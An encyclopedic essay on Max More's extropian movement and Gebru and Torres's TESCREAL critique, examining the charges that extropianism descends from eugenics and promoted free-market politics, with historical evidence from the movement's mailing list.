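# Max More, Extropianism and the TESCREAL Critique

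## Extropianism and the TESCREAL label

Extropianism is a philosophy of self-improvement through science and technology. Its main author is the philosopher Max More. The movement that formed around it in California at the end of the 1980s was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In 2023, long after the movement had closed its institute, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made extropianism the E in TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven ideologies that they trace to eugenics and hold responsible for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

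### The movement, 1988 to 2006

More grew up in Bristol, studied at Oxford, and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to work on a doctorate in philosophy. He had already joined Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In August or September 1988, he and a friend who used the name T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes a wild mixture of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration, mind uploading (copying a mind onto a computer) and alternative social systems. The magazine's readers became a network, with an email list from 1991, a conference from 1994 and a website from 1996. The website absorbed the magazine in 1997.

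T. O. Morrow was Tom Bell, who founded the Extropy Institute with More. The institute's closing letter, *Next Steps*, gives 1990 as the founding year. Some accounts of the TESCREAL argument give 1988, the year the magazine began. The letter credits Bell with coining the word "extropy" and More with writing the philosophy, though journalists have often credited More with the word too, as Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* did.

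Also in 1990, More published the essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", which gave "transhumanism" its modern sense: a family of philosophies of life that aim to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits through science and technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, had already used the word in the 1950s. A *Transhumanist FAQ* that credits More with the definition quotes Huxley's phrase "man remaining man" to distinguish his view from More's. But it also acknowledges that Huxley alluded to a new species that humans might one day become, which makes the distinction less clear.

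The movement was never large. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, crammed into an apartment in Culver City. Extropianism matters to the later controversy mostly because of its email list, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active in the 1990s, long before either was well known.

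In 2006 the institute's board voted unanimously to close it. Natasha Vita-More, its president, told members that the board deemed the mission "essentially completed", and listed the journal, the Principles of Extropy, five conferences, the email lists and a 2004 summit on the conservative backlash against new technology. A former board member, in an account that the Lifeboat Foundation published, gave another reason, that the institute had little financial support. Vita-More also posted the announcement to the movement's list, as *Extropy Institute's Future*, and said a campaign for the "Proactionary Principle" would come next. Under this principle, the extropians' answer to the precautionary principle, policymakers should consider what would be lost by blocking a technology as well as the risk of allowing it.

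### Extropy and its principles

More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An extropian seeks to increase it. Later wording limited "system" to a living or organisational one and added a "drive" for improvement to the capacity. The word plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, but extropy cannot be measured and is a metaphor that combines several things the extropians valued. The Extropy Institute itself called it "a symbol for continued progress".

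More put those values into a list and kept revising it. The early versions had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. During the 1998 revision, as he announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, he replaced spontaneous order with open society, a change that matters for the movement's politics. The last version, from 2003, has seven, which survive in The Rational Argumentator's copy of the *Principles of Extropy* and elsewhere. In outline, an extropian should live by these:

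- Perpetual progress: keep seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness and an open-ended lifespan, and work to remove the political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on them.
- Self-transformation: improve yourself ethically, intellectually and physically, through learning and experiment, and through technology that augments body and brain.
- Practical optimism: act on positive expectations, and avoid blind faith as much as stagnant pessimism.
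- Intelligent technology: apply science and technology creatively to get past the "natural" limits that biology and culture impose.
- Open society: support free communication and dispersed power, and oppose authoritarian control.
- Self-direction: think for yourself, take responsibility for your life, and respect the same freedom in others.
- Rational thinking: prefer reason to dogma, and keep your own beliefs open to criticism.

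The headings do not mention AI, heredity or markets. More says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by the transhumanist association Humanity+, that this was deliberate, because the Principles were not meant to specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies. A critic therefore has to look below the headings, in the earlier versions, or in what people wrote on the list. More's critics can make better use of another claim in the same essay, that the Principles were the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism and contain crucial elements shared by every existing form of it. Anyone who wants to treat extropianism as the parent of later movements can cite More, its founder, in support.

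### Where the acronym came from

Gebru works on algorithmic bias. She co-founded the group Black in AI and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter large technology companies' influence on AI. Torres is a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction. Midlane (2025) gives Torres's affiliation as Case Western Reserve University in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*.

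Torres once belonged to the community they now criticize. They told the writer R. U. Sirius that they first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it so much that their second published paper was a critique. They later came to accept it, and spent years among people who worked on existential risk and eventually called themselves longtermists. In a public conversation with Gebru in 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres admitted to having been "a bit oblivious" to the discriminatory attitudes in that community. Because of this history, Torres knows the literature better than most critics, but is also a former believer writing about old associates. Readers may want to keep both facts in mind.

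Gebru proposed the joint paper. She wanted to write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, but had to list so many affiliations for each person she named that she could not get to her point. Bostrom, the worst case, was a transhumanist and former extropian who expected the singularity (a runaway leap in machine intelligence), worked closely with Goertzel, ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation, and helped to found longtermism. Torres suggested the acronym as shorthand.

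The label was in use before the paper about it was published. Gebru used it on social media in early 2023, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. In May 2023, Dave Troy wrote about it in the Washington Spectator and Anjana Ahuja in the Financial Times. Torres explained it at length that June in Truthdig, in an article titled "The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares". "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" came out in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, after many people had already been arguing about the word for a year.

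The letters run roughly in order of appearance. Most of the dates below follow a digest of the paper by the organisation Globaia.

| Ideology | Core idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits, and perhaps become "posthuman" | The word 1957, the movement late 1980s |
| Extropianism | More's version of transhumanism, built on the Principles of Extropy | The magazine, 1988 |
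| Singularitarianism | A rapid leap to superhuman intelligence is coming, and people should bring it about | The word, 1991 |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Posthumans and thinking machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many adherents conclude that AI is the problem to work on | Yudkowsky's site LessWrong, 2009 |
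| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited resources | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | The far future may hold so many people that shaping it outweighs almost any present concern | Late 2010s |

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. The other three ideologies fit less closely. Gebru herself said at the Truthdig event that the "REAL" half of the acronym need not be transhumanist, although she saw a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether a label for such a loosely connected set of beliefs is informative. This concern applies less to extropianism, because it is one of the four more closely related ideologies.

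### The argument

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises their First Monday paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they divide eugenics into two waves. The first, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the "human stock" over generations by influencing who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, once genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. On this account, transhumanism links the two waves because first-wave eugenicists developed the idea and its modern followers combined it with the new technology. They add that the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave persisted in the second. In this lineage, Extropianism is the first organised group of modern transhumanists.

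The movements also share many of the same people. Bostrom is the main example, and Yudkowsky's affiliations are almost as broad, from the Extropians list through singularitarianism to LessWrong. Gebru and Torres also place Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in several of the categories. Most of these connections are easy to document. They show that people and money moved between the movements, but not which ideas moved with them.

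The third step is a shared picture of the future in which humans become posthuman, live indefinitely, settle space and enjoy radical abundance, with superintelligent AI as the most direct way there. It also has an apocalyptic side, since a badly built AGI might kill everyone. Torres therefore treats AI "doomers", who expect that outcome, and "accelerationists", who want AGI as fast as possible, as two schools within one worldview, differing mainly over how likely catastrophe is. This is the boldest claim in the argument because it counts the loudest opponents of the AGI race as members of the movement behind it.

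Finally, Jaiswal reports the claim that current and former billionaires, among them Musk, Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and that this has motivated much of the research towards AGI. Torres points to Tallinn's early investment in the AI company DeepMind. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres explains that believers in utopia think it is probably impossible without AGI, so they must build AGI quickly while making sure that they can control it. Gebru and Torres's practical objection to this pursuit is that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has said what it is for. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability for the harm that such systems already do.

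Two concessions limit the causal claim. Torres grants in the Truthdig article that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the ideologies the other, "no less integral" part of the explanation. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to them. Their thesis is about what started the race and what steers it, which is harder to test than a claim about what its participants believe.

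### Why a defunct movement has a letter, and who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres concedes that extropianism, alone among the seven ideologies, is "mostly defunct". They include it because it helped form the bundle and because it merged into the later ideologies, passing on values "like" perpetual progress, self-transformation, rational thinking and intelligent technology. All four are headings from the 2003 Principles. Torres does not mention the other three, which are practical optimism, open society and self-direction. More made his case for individual freedom under the last two. The word "like" allows for other values, but the legacy Torres describes leaves out most of extropianism's politics.

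Torres defines a TESCREAList in two ways in the same article. Early on, the term means someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". Later, Torres proposes to count "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Altman, the effective altruist William MacAskill and the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as examples.

Being an extropian is enough to make More a TESCREAList under the second definition, but not under the first. The first would require him to endorse at least four of the seven ideologies, and being an extropian establishes only two. He meets the second because Torres describes extropianism as a variety of transhumanism, so one commitment counts as two. "Linked to" is also much weaker than "endorses". Read loosely, it would include Torres, who has links to both transhumanism and longtermism. A writer who calls More a TESCREAList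 under the second definition has said little more than that he is an extropian, and cannot assume that he shares the longtermists' calculations or Yudkowsky's fears about AI.

Apart from the label, three charges against extropianism remain: that it descends from eugenics, that its politics are free-market, and that it is responsible for both the AI race and the fear of AI doom. The first and third come directly from the steps of the argument. The second comes from how the critics describe the movement. Globaia's digest presents it as a libertarian variant of transhumanism whose followers want free individuals and free markets, rather than governments, to steer the future. That description comes from the principle of spontaneous order, which More dropped in 1998.

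## The eugenics charge and More's answer

Critics compared the extropians with eugenicists about twenty years before anyone wrote about TESCREAL. In the early 2000s the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a group critical of human genetic engineering, listed the Extropy Institute in *Advocates for transhuman* as a key transhumanist organisation. CGS argued that transhumanists and traditional eugenicists "share an obsession" with using genetic and reproductive technologies to create superior human beings, and quoted More's 1999 declaration that it was time "to amend the human constitution". CGS also knew the usual defence, in which some transhumanists define eugenics as authoritarian, which excludes their own proposals. Much of the charge still depends on whether that definition is fair.

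### From state programmes to parental choice

First-wave eugenicists wanted governments to encourage childbearing among people they considered fit (positive eugenics) and to discourage or prevent it among everyone else (negative eugenics). California alone sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, according to Torres in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Fear of "dysgenic" decline, in which the less able outbreed the more able, also motivated immigration limits and bans on interracial marriage.

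In the second wave, individuals and parents make the decisions instead of the state. Philosophers use the term "liberal eugenics" for this kind of genetic selection or enhancement, which people choose for themselves or their children. Torres says that transhumanism as a whole is a form of liberal eugenics. The label fits what transhumanists propose for reproduction, but it is a poor fit for cryonics or an adult's attempt to live longer, since neither affects anyone's children.

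Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He titled a chapter of a 1957 book "Transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he had not abandoned eugenics when he promoted the word. *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023) names him, along with the geneticists Hermann Muller and J. B. S. Haldane, among those who still argued for eugenics in the 1960s. Torres grants that Huxley, after watching the Nazis rise, decided that eugenicists should reject racism.

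In the First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres place extropianism in this lineage. They also write in the abstract that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". That claim is about a present-day movement, not the extropians of the 1990s. Evidence about the extropians themselves has to come from Torres's Truthdig article and, through it, the archive of the Extropians list.

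### Bostrom's email of August 1996

The thread began with David Musick, a list member who had recommended offending people. In *Offending People's Minds* he explained that he meant presenting ideas "very bluntly and matter-of-factly", not insulting people. Nick Bostrom, then 23 and a graduate student in London, replied on 24 August. His *Re: Offending People's Minds* gave an example of the style he admired: "Blacks are more stupid than whites." He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, meaning that black people probably had a lower average IQ. He added that he did not dislike black people or want anyone to treat them badly, and that he might have the facts wrong. But he said most people would hear hatred in the sentence, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear. His advice was tactical, since many people on the list would appreciate such provocation but outsiders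 might not.

Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread to check that it was genuine, which one of them confirmed. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's long-time collaborator, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom then published his *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023, before Torres had written about it. He completely repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive, and said that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised within 24 hours of writing it. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, writing that this was not his area of expertise and that he would leave the debate to others.

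Torres objects mainly to that last answer, because Bostrom had withdrawn the slur but left the claim about race and intelligence open. Oxford University, his employer, investigated. It concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere, according to an extract Bostrom later added to the apology.

The archive makes the words "then or now" hard to accept. One member told Bostrom that he could pick precisely the word he wanted. In his reply of 26 August, Bostrom asked why he kept using provocative terms when technical ones existed, and answered that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still defending the sentence, and suggested that a critic had perhaps taken "Blacks are" to mean "All blacks are". He may well have apologised for the slur within a day, as he says, but he kept defending the claim about averages,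 and his wording of it, for most of a week.

Two other members, Sarah Marr and Eric Watt Forste, objected mainly to Bostrom's wording. Marr told him that "stupid" was too emotive a word for an objective statement, so he was not being as objective as he supposed. She also worried about "collateral damage to Extropianism as a whole" from what Musick had posted in a public debate on the website HotWired. Forste, in a reply of 31 August, warned Bostrom that people who insist on speaking in easily misunderstood ways will get into trouble. He had no problem with assertions about "the statistics of human psychology" if Bostrom freed them from emotional baggage. Torres reports that some members did oppose the racism itself.

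In a post from the same month, More wrote that Musick's manner on HotWired would make readers put up "mental barriers". He wrote this before Bostrom's email, so it can't be cited as his view of the email.

### What the posts show about the movement

One email by a student on an unmoderated list is weak evidence about a philosophy. The Extropy Institute's position was the opposite of Bostrom's. Its *Transhumanist FAQ* describes the philosophy as "fundamentally opposed to any form of racism" and rejects "racialist eugenics" on moral and scientific grounds. However, the FAQ dates from several years after the email, so it cannot show what members thought in 1996. The word "racialist" also leaves room for genetic selection not based on race.

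Torres also cites a list member who called himself Den Otter and ended an email by wishing for the separation of the white and black races. Some others objected. Torres's other example is from 1997, when the MIT Extropians, a student group, wrote on their website and in a pamphlet for new students that the average woman at the university was less intelligent and ambitious than the average man. They made the same claim about "underrepresented" minorities compared with other students. The pamphlet is stronger evidence than Bostrom's email because a group wrote it, under the movement's name, for people it wanted to reach.

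These examples show that people could express racist and sexist opinions in extropian circles and remain part of the conversation. Torres goes further and says such ideas were "common then". Three examples from a busy list and a student group cannot establish that. To test the claim, someone would have to read the archive systematically and count both the posts and the objections.

The email is also weak evidence of eugenics in particular because, as the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell noticed, it does not appear to mention the subject. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which Torres also quotes, is better evidence. In it, Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers to humanity and speculates that people might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". This is the eugenicists' old worry about who has children, stated by a former extropian in an early longtermist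 text. The passage supports the critics' claim that the attitudes lasted, but it is evidence about Bostrom, and any claim about More's views would need separate evidence.

### What More wrote about children's genes

Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes an early text in which More predicts that "individuals, couples or groups" will decide on their children's genetic constitution, eliminating "deficiencies" and maximising mental health, physical capacities and emotional stability. After an omission, the quotation continues: "There should be no authoritarian government control over such choices." Philosophy for Life contrasts this with H. G. Wells, who wanted a world state with a ministry of eugenics, and concludes that the extropians had a similar goal but a very different method.

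More kept to this position in March 1999, when a list member cited the FAQ's example of an elite that decides which genetic modifications are compulsory. He replied that the passage plainly described transhumanists who were not extropians. He also wrote in the *Transhumanist FAQ* that a ruling elite which forced an augmentation on people would violate the principles of self-direction and open society. His principles therefore exclude the compulsory programmes of the first wave but not liberal eugenics, which the early text recommends without naming it.

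Other people on the list were less consistent. *Transhumanist medical ethics?*, a post from 1999, suggested that giving birth to a baby known to have Down's syndrome was "immoral or misguided", and that the obligation to prevent the condition would grow once engineers could correct it in a fetus. On whether the law should then require parents to do so, the post said "I think maybe we do". The following year, another member assumed that extropians would oppose any government regulation of human genetic engineering. Robert Bradbury (2000) replied "Careful!" and warned about the dangers of knowledge.

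### Huxley, the Enlightenment and morphological freedom

More's defence against this charge comes from writing he did for other purposes. *True Transhumanism, Part 1*, the opening essay of his 2023 series, names Francis Fukuyama, Steve Bannon and several other critics, but not Gebru or Torres. It still bears on their argument, because in it More accepts that Huxley used the word "transhumanism" earlier, but says that he himself "first (and independently) coined the modern sense".

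More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a chapter of the 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, that Huxley wrote only a brief chapter and never developed his view into a philosophy, and that his use of the word came to light years after the later movement had coined it again. If so, the shared word alone does not prove that the movement descends from Huxley. Yet the Extropy Institute's FAQ, in a passage on the movement's history, says that Huxley's "precursory ideas" were already known. Both can be true, because a person can know Huxley's ideas about evolution without knowing his name for them. But in that case, More arrived independently at the name and perhaps little else.

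Even without Huxley, transhumanism's intellectual ancestry would include eugenicists. The same essay by More lists "proto-transhumanists" who may have influenced the movement indirectly. One is Haldane, listed for a 1924 book in which he foresaw humans directing their own evolution. Four decades later, Haldane was arguing for eugenics.

More prefers to begin the history of transhumanism with the Enlightenment. He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, whose last book, published in 1795, a year after his death, imagined improvements to "our natural organization itself" and a human lifespan with no assignable limit. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* likewise finds transhumanism's roots in rational humanism. Condorcet wrote long before Galton, so the wish to improve human beings is older than eugenics. This only partly helps More because, as Torres observes, the eugenicists also appealed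 to science, evidence and reason. Transhumanists could therefore share an Enlightenment ancestry with them.

A better answer is morphological freedom, the claimed right to change one's own body and mind or to leave them as they are. More describes the aim as enabling each person to alter and improve the body "by our own standards". First-wave eugenicists judged people by a common standard and treated them as breeding stock. Morphological freedom sets no common standard, and people who want to stay unenhanced have the same right as those who want a new body. For adults deciding for themselves, this is a real difference from eugenics.

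### Whether ancestry discredits an idea

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, in their 2023 article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", reply that the link to eugenics is guilt by association. Hughes has long argued for a left-wing transhumanism, so he has no stake in defending the extropians' economics. Their reply is right on the question of descent, because whether it is good to slow ageing does not depend on what Huxley thought about breeding. Huxley was also UNESCO's first director-general and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, as Seen & Unseen records, and few people would reject nature conservation because of his involvement.

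More's reply is weaker against the claim that the attitudes persisted, because that claim is about living people. Association is poor proof of it but a good reason to investigate, and Torres did so and found Bostrom's email and the MIT pamphlet. The critics still need to connect those attitudes with what extropians proposed. They can do this for Bostrom, who wrote about race and IQ and later about dysgenic pressures. For More, they have a shared word, a shared mailing list and his support for parental choice. Only his support for parental choice concerns his ideas, and it would raise the same questions without any link to Huxley.

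### Whether free choice is enough

If the state stays out of reproduction, it cannot sterilise anyone. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a deficiency, and More takes the answer for granted in his early text. Disability scholars have pressed this point hardest. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) calls transhumanism "newgenics" and ties it to ableism, the assumption that disabled lives are worth less. Parents who each choose freely could still produce a society with very few disabled people and little patience for those who remain. The *Transhumanist FAQ* lists a question about how disabled people would fit into a transhumanist future but leaves it unanswered. Several other questions also lack answers, so the FAQ is probably unfinished rather than evasive.

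Social pressure can also reduce freedom without any law. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by Philosophy for Life, Bostrom forecasts how attitudes might change. Parents would see elite schools fill up with "genetically selected children" and want the same advantages for their own, while nations that held back would risk becoming "cognitive backwaters". His forecast also explains how a voluntary practice becomes hard to refuse. A commenter on the forum post *Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* asks how anyone would protect the freedom not to select "in practice", and imagines a teacher disgusted that a neurodivergent pupil "was not deselected". More's principles forbid compulsion by an elite but deal much less with pressure from employers, schools and neighbours.

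Defenders of parental choice fairly reply that embryo screening is already ordinary medicine. Bostrom notes in his apology that parents undergoing IVF can have embryos screened in the United States and the United Kingdom. If that is eugenics, the word applies to many people who have never heard of extropianism, and critics have to explain what is wrong with the practice as well as name it. A ban would also mean the state again decides which children people may have. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the step from preventing disease to enhancement, which More welcomed and many supporters of screening do not.

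Morphological freedom does not settle that disagreement, because it is a right over one's own body, and an embryo can neither choose nor refuse a change. In another passage that Philosophy for Life quotes, Bostrom distinguishes "morphological freedom", which covers what people do to themselves, from "reproductive freedom", which covers what parents choose when they have children. A defence of reproductive freedom has to rest on parental authority. Parents already make lasting decisions for children who cannot consent, and no child consents to an unaltered genome either. Selecting among embryos is a further case, because it determines which child is born without altering anyone's body.

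Parental authority has limits, however. Even the 1999 post on Down's syndrome called it unacceptable to create a being that would suffer greatly with no way out. More's principle of self-direction implies another limit, because under it people should respect in others the freedom they claim for themselves, and those others include the adult their child will become. Parents who applied this principle would have more reason to give a child resistance to disease, which is useful in almost any life, than a temperament chosen to suit their own plans.

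## The charge of free-market politics

More's early text on choosing children's genes was part of an essay about markets. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) distinguished designed order, such as a car or a computer program, from "spontaneous" order that nobody designs, such as a language, a species or a market. The idea, which drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, became one of the movement's five principles. By the mid-1990s critics were attacking the politics that followed from it, almost thirty years before the TESCREAL paper.

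### What the extropians published

More's case for markets starts from the limits of a planner's knowledge. Much of a producer's skill is tacit, meaning she can use it but could not explain it to an official, and economic statistics are out of date by the time anyone has collected them. Markets avoid this problem because buyers and sellers can respond to prices without understanding the whole economy. This system works only if people respect private property and each person's ownership of themselves. More would allow force only against those who violate these rights.

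He applied this to transhumanism, arguing that governments should repeal their laws on self-experimentation and could start by dismantling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. He blamed the FDA's restrictions for many thousands of early deaths a year. He declined to say in the essay whether a market needs a state.

More's co-founder, Bell (1991), made the anarcho-capitalist case in *Privately Produced Law*, in the same issue of *Extropy*, that even law should come from competing private suppliers. One of his models was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve neighbours stood surety for each other. They paid the fines of members who broke the law and expelled repeat offenders, whom nobody would then deal with. Bell saw a modern equivalent in commercial arbitration, and noted that the largest American arbitration association took 52,520 cases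 in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980. He also reported the objection that private judges depend on state courts to enforce their rulings, but thought other writers had answered it.

In 1997, Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, pointed out that a market in law need not produce a free-market society, because living under a libertarian rule may be "prohibitively expensive" where most people despise it.

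The magazine had covered anarchism before this. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki index of the magazine's contents, lists articles called "Arch-Anarchy", "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'" in the fifth issue. More wrote the second and co-wrote the third. In *Deep Anarchy List Created*, a list member posting as upgrade (2000) quoted a passage from "Deep Anarchy" in which More mocks anarchists for joining the Libertarian Party to hasten the end of the system.

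The extropians also wanted to end government control of money. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* traces More's interest to Hayek, who wanted private currencies, and to the cryptographer David Chaum, who wanted electronic payments that nobody could spy on. Finney explained Chaum's system over seven pages of *Extropy* in 1993, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *How Extropian Quest for Digital Cash Secured Our Trips to the Stars*. A later issue had three articles on digital money, including More's on Hayek. Fear of surveillance motivated them as much as enthusiasm for markets did. More had already asked in his 1991 essay for email to have the same legal protection as paper mail.

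### The critics of the 1990s and after

The sociologist James Hughes began as a critic of the extropians, two decades before he defended transhumanism against the eugenics charge. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) says Ed Regis's 1994 Wired article made the group much more visible. More told Regis that he had changed his name from O'Connor as a constant reminder "to keep moving forward".

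Journalists soon noticed the extropians' economics. Jim McClellan's 1995 cover story for the Observer, *The Tomorrow People*, introduced them as libertarians "who want to privatise the oceans and the air". More meant the proposal seriously. His 1991 essay treats pollution as a cost that the polluter escapes because property rights are incomplete. In the Ottawa Citizen's version of the story, *Up, up and away*, More denied that the extropians were elitists and said that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

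Paulina Borsook, who wrote for Wired, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996. According to Hughes, she accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later wrote *Cyberselfish*, a book about the technology industry's libertarian culture. To answer her, More would have to show that extropians care what happens to other people. He added a passage to the 1998 Principles saying that self-transformation "implies not self-absorption" but an effort to understand others and act for mutual benefit. The 2003 version also encourages benevolence, but Borsook would probably have found it inadequate, because it describes a disposition to help without any obligation to sacrifice one's own interests.

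Ben Goertzel, who later wrote the manifesto of modern cosmism and so belongs to TESCREAL himself, made a more detailed case in *The Extropian Creed*. He doubted that unfettered technology would help the poor in the end, but accepted that it might. It bothered him that extropians and other libertarians wrote so little about how this would happen. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, an extropian hero, who had called the social effects of robots "largely irrelevant" because humans would be left behind anyway. Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, an extropian, once told him, "tongue only halfway in cheek", that people who could not pay for air should suffocate, though Goertzel adds that Chislenko was unfailingly generous in real life. Both are remarks by individuals, and More had described an ideal extropian who would "exude benevolence". But Goertzel's complaint does not depend on these remarks,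 and answering it would require explaining how and by when poor people would get the technology.

Hughes, a transhumanist who wanted the movement to grow, attacked its free-market politics. He argued that its "elitist, male, American libertarianism" left it unable to respond to public worries about the equity and safety of new technology. He cited polls of the Extropians list from early 2002, in which more than 80% of respondents were men and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Natasha Vita-More had announced a political action group in 2001 to defend new technologies against their opponents. Hughes expected real campaigns, such as one over stem cells, to force extropians to notice how much the state does for science. To refute his criticism, they would have needed a policy on access that people outside the movement could support.

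### How spontaneous order left the Principles

Hughes knew that More had revised the Principles and thought the new version much more moderate. He dated the revision to 2000 and attributed it to outside criticism, less libertarian newcomers and, presumably, More's own "philosophical maturation". More's posts to the list show that the change dates from 1998 and that he had been thinking about it long before then.

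In August 1996, More told Sarah Marr that he had been considering removing spontaneous order for "well over a year", so his doubts began in 1995 at the latest. He wrote that most people did not understand the idea, and that it might imply that extropians liked all spontaneous orders and whatever they produced. That implication was a problem for a transhumanist, because evolution was one of the main examples in his 1991 essay and had produced the human body, which he wanted to redesign.

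More's politics had not changed at this stage. He planned to replace the principle with "Self-Ownership", and the components he listed for it that September included free markets and spontaneous order. Two years later, spontaneous order returned in the draft of version 3.0, in a form that one list member found much more pro-capitalist than before. More defended the draft on 10 September 1998, writing that the pro-market statement clearly set extropianism apart from other kinds of transhumanism and that he "wouldn't want to lose that uniqueness".

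A month later, on 11 October, More wrote that comments on the draft had made him think again, and that he was dropping spontaneous order and "any talk of markets as fundamental". A member, J. Maxwell Legg, had proposed an economy without money, and More now wanted the Principles to be compatible with it, if anyone could make it work. He still thought that markets in some form were usually the best arrangement and would be for a long time, but he no longer required extropians to agree.

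The edits go well beyond the fifth principle. The table compares version 2.6, which More wrote in January 1996, with *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998).

| Subject | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalism | "rational, market-mediated" | "rational, non-coercive" |
| What encourages conservation | "The market price system" | "An effective economic system" |
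| Political order | Society is moving away from democracy towards "a polycentric system of distributed power" | Extropians can pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, under the rule of law |
| Economic structures | The free market embodies spontaneous order | No economic structure is an ultimate end |

Version 3.0 also adds a disclaimer that the document "does not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". By 2003, "conclusions" had become "policies" in the copy kept by The Rational Argumentator. The disclaimer describes the later versions fairly, but it fails as a reply to critics of the early movement, because version 2.6 did specify a policy, the free market, and put Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* among the first ten books to read.

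Goertzel wrote in 2000 that extropian doctrine explicitly excluded socialists. That is hard to reconcile with version 3.0, which excludes theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian systems, or with More's welcome for an economy without money. Hughes argues more convincingly that the members had not changed along with the text, and his poll supports this. He also thought More's new economics reading list still leaned towards anarcho-capitalism, but David Friedman is the only anarchist in the part he quotes, and the list also includes Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*.

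### A life-extension treatment that costs a million dollars

Suppose a treatment adds twenty healthy years and costs a million dollars. On the extropian view, the rich will buy it first, and their money helps everyone else by paying for improvements and attracting competitors, who bring the price down. Extropians think regulators mostly hinder this process, since people whom the treatment would have saved die during each year of delay.

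How far the price falls depends on why it was high. If one company holds a patent, the price should drop when the patent expires and others can make the drug. If each patient needs months of work from scarce specialists, the price could stay high for decades. Waiting also matters more here than with most products, such as phones, because an eighty-year-old who has to wait ten years for this treatment will probably die first.

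The World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom organised in 1997 as a politically broader alternative to the extropians, considered what to do about such inequalities. Hughes reports that its FAQ first makes the trickle-down argument that poorer people today have technologies only the wealthy used to have. The FAQ then concedes that enhancement could widen the gap, because people who can afford greater intelligence would use it to make even more money. Longer lives could also widen it by giving the rich more decades to invest. The FAQ rejects a ban on enhancement and suggests instead that a society that finds the inequality unacceptable should redistribute more wealth, and could have social security pay for genetic enhancements.

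More has complained that socialists object to any advance that is not instantly cheap for everyone. This is a good reply to someone who would ban a million-dollar treatment, since a ban helps nobody who is ill and delays the cheaper version. It does not address the position of Hughes, who wants public money to shorten the wait for affordable treatment.

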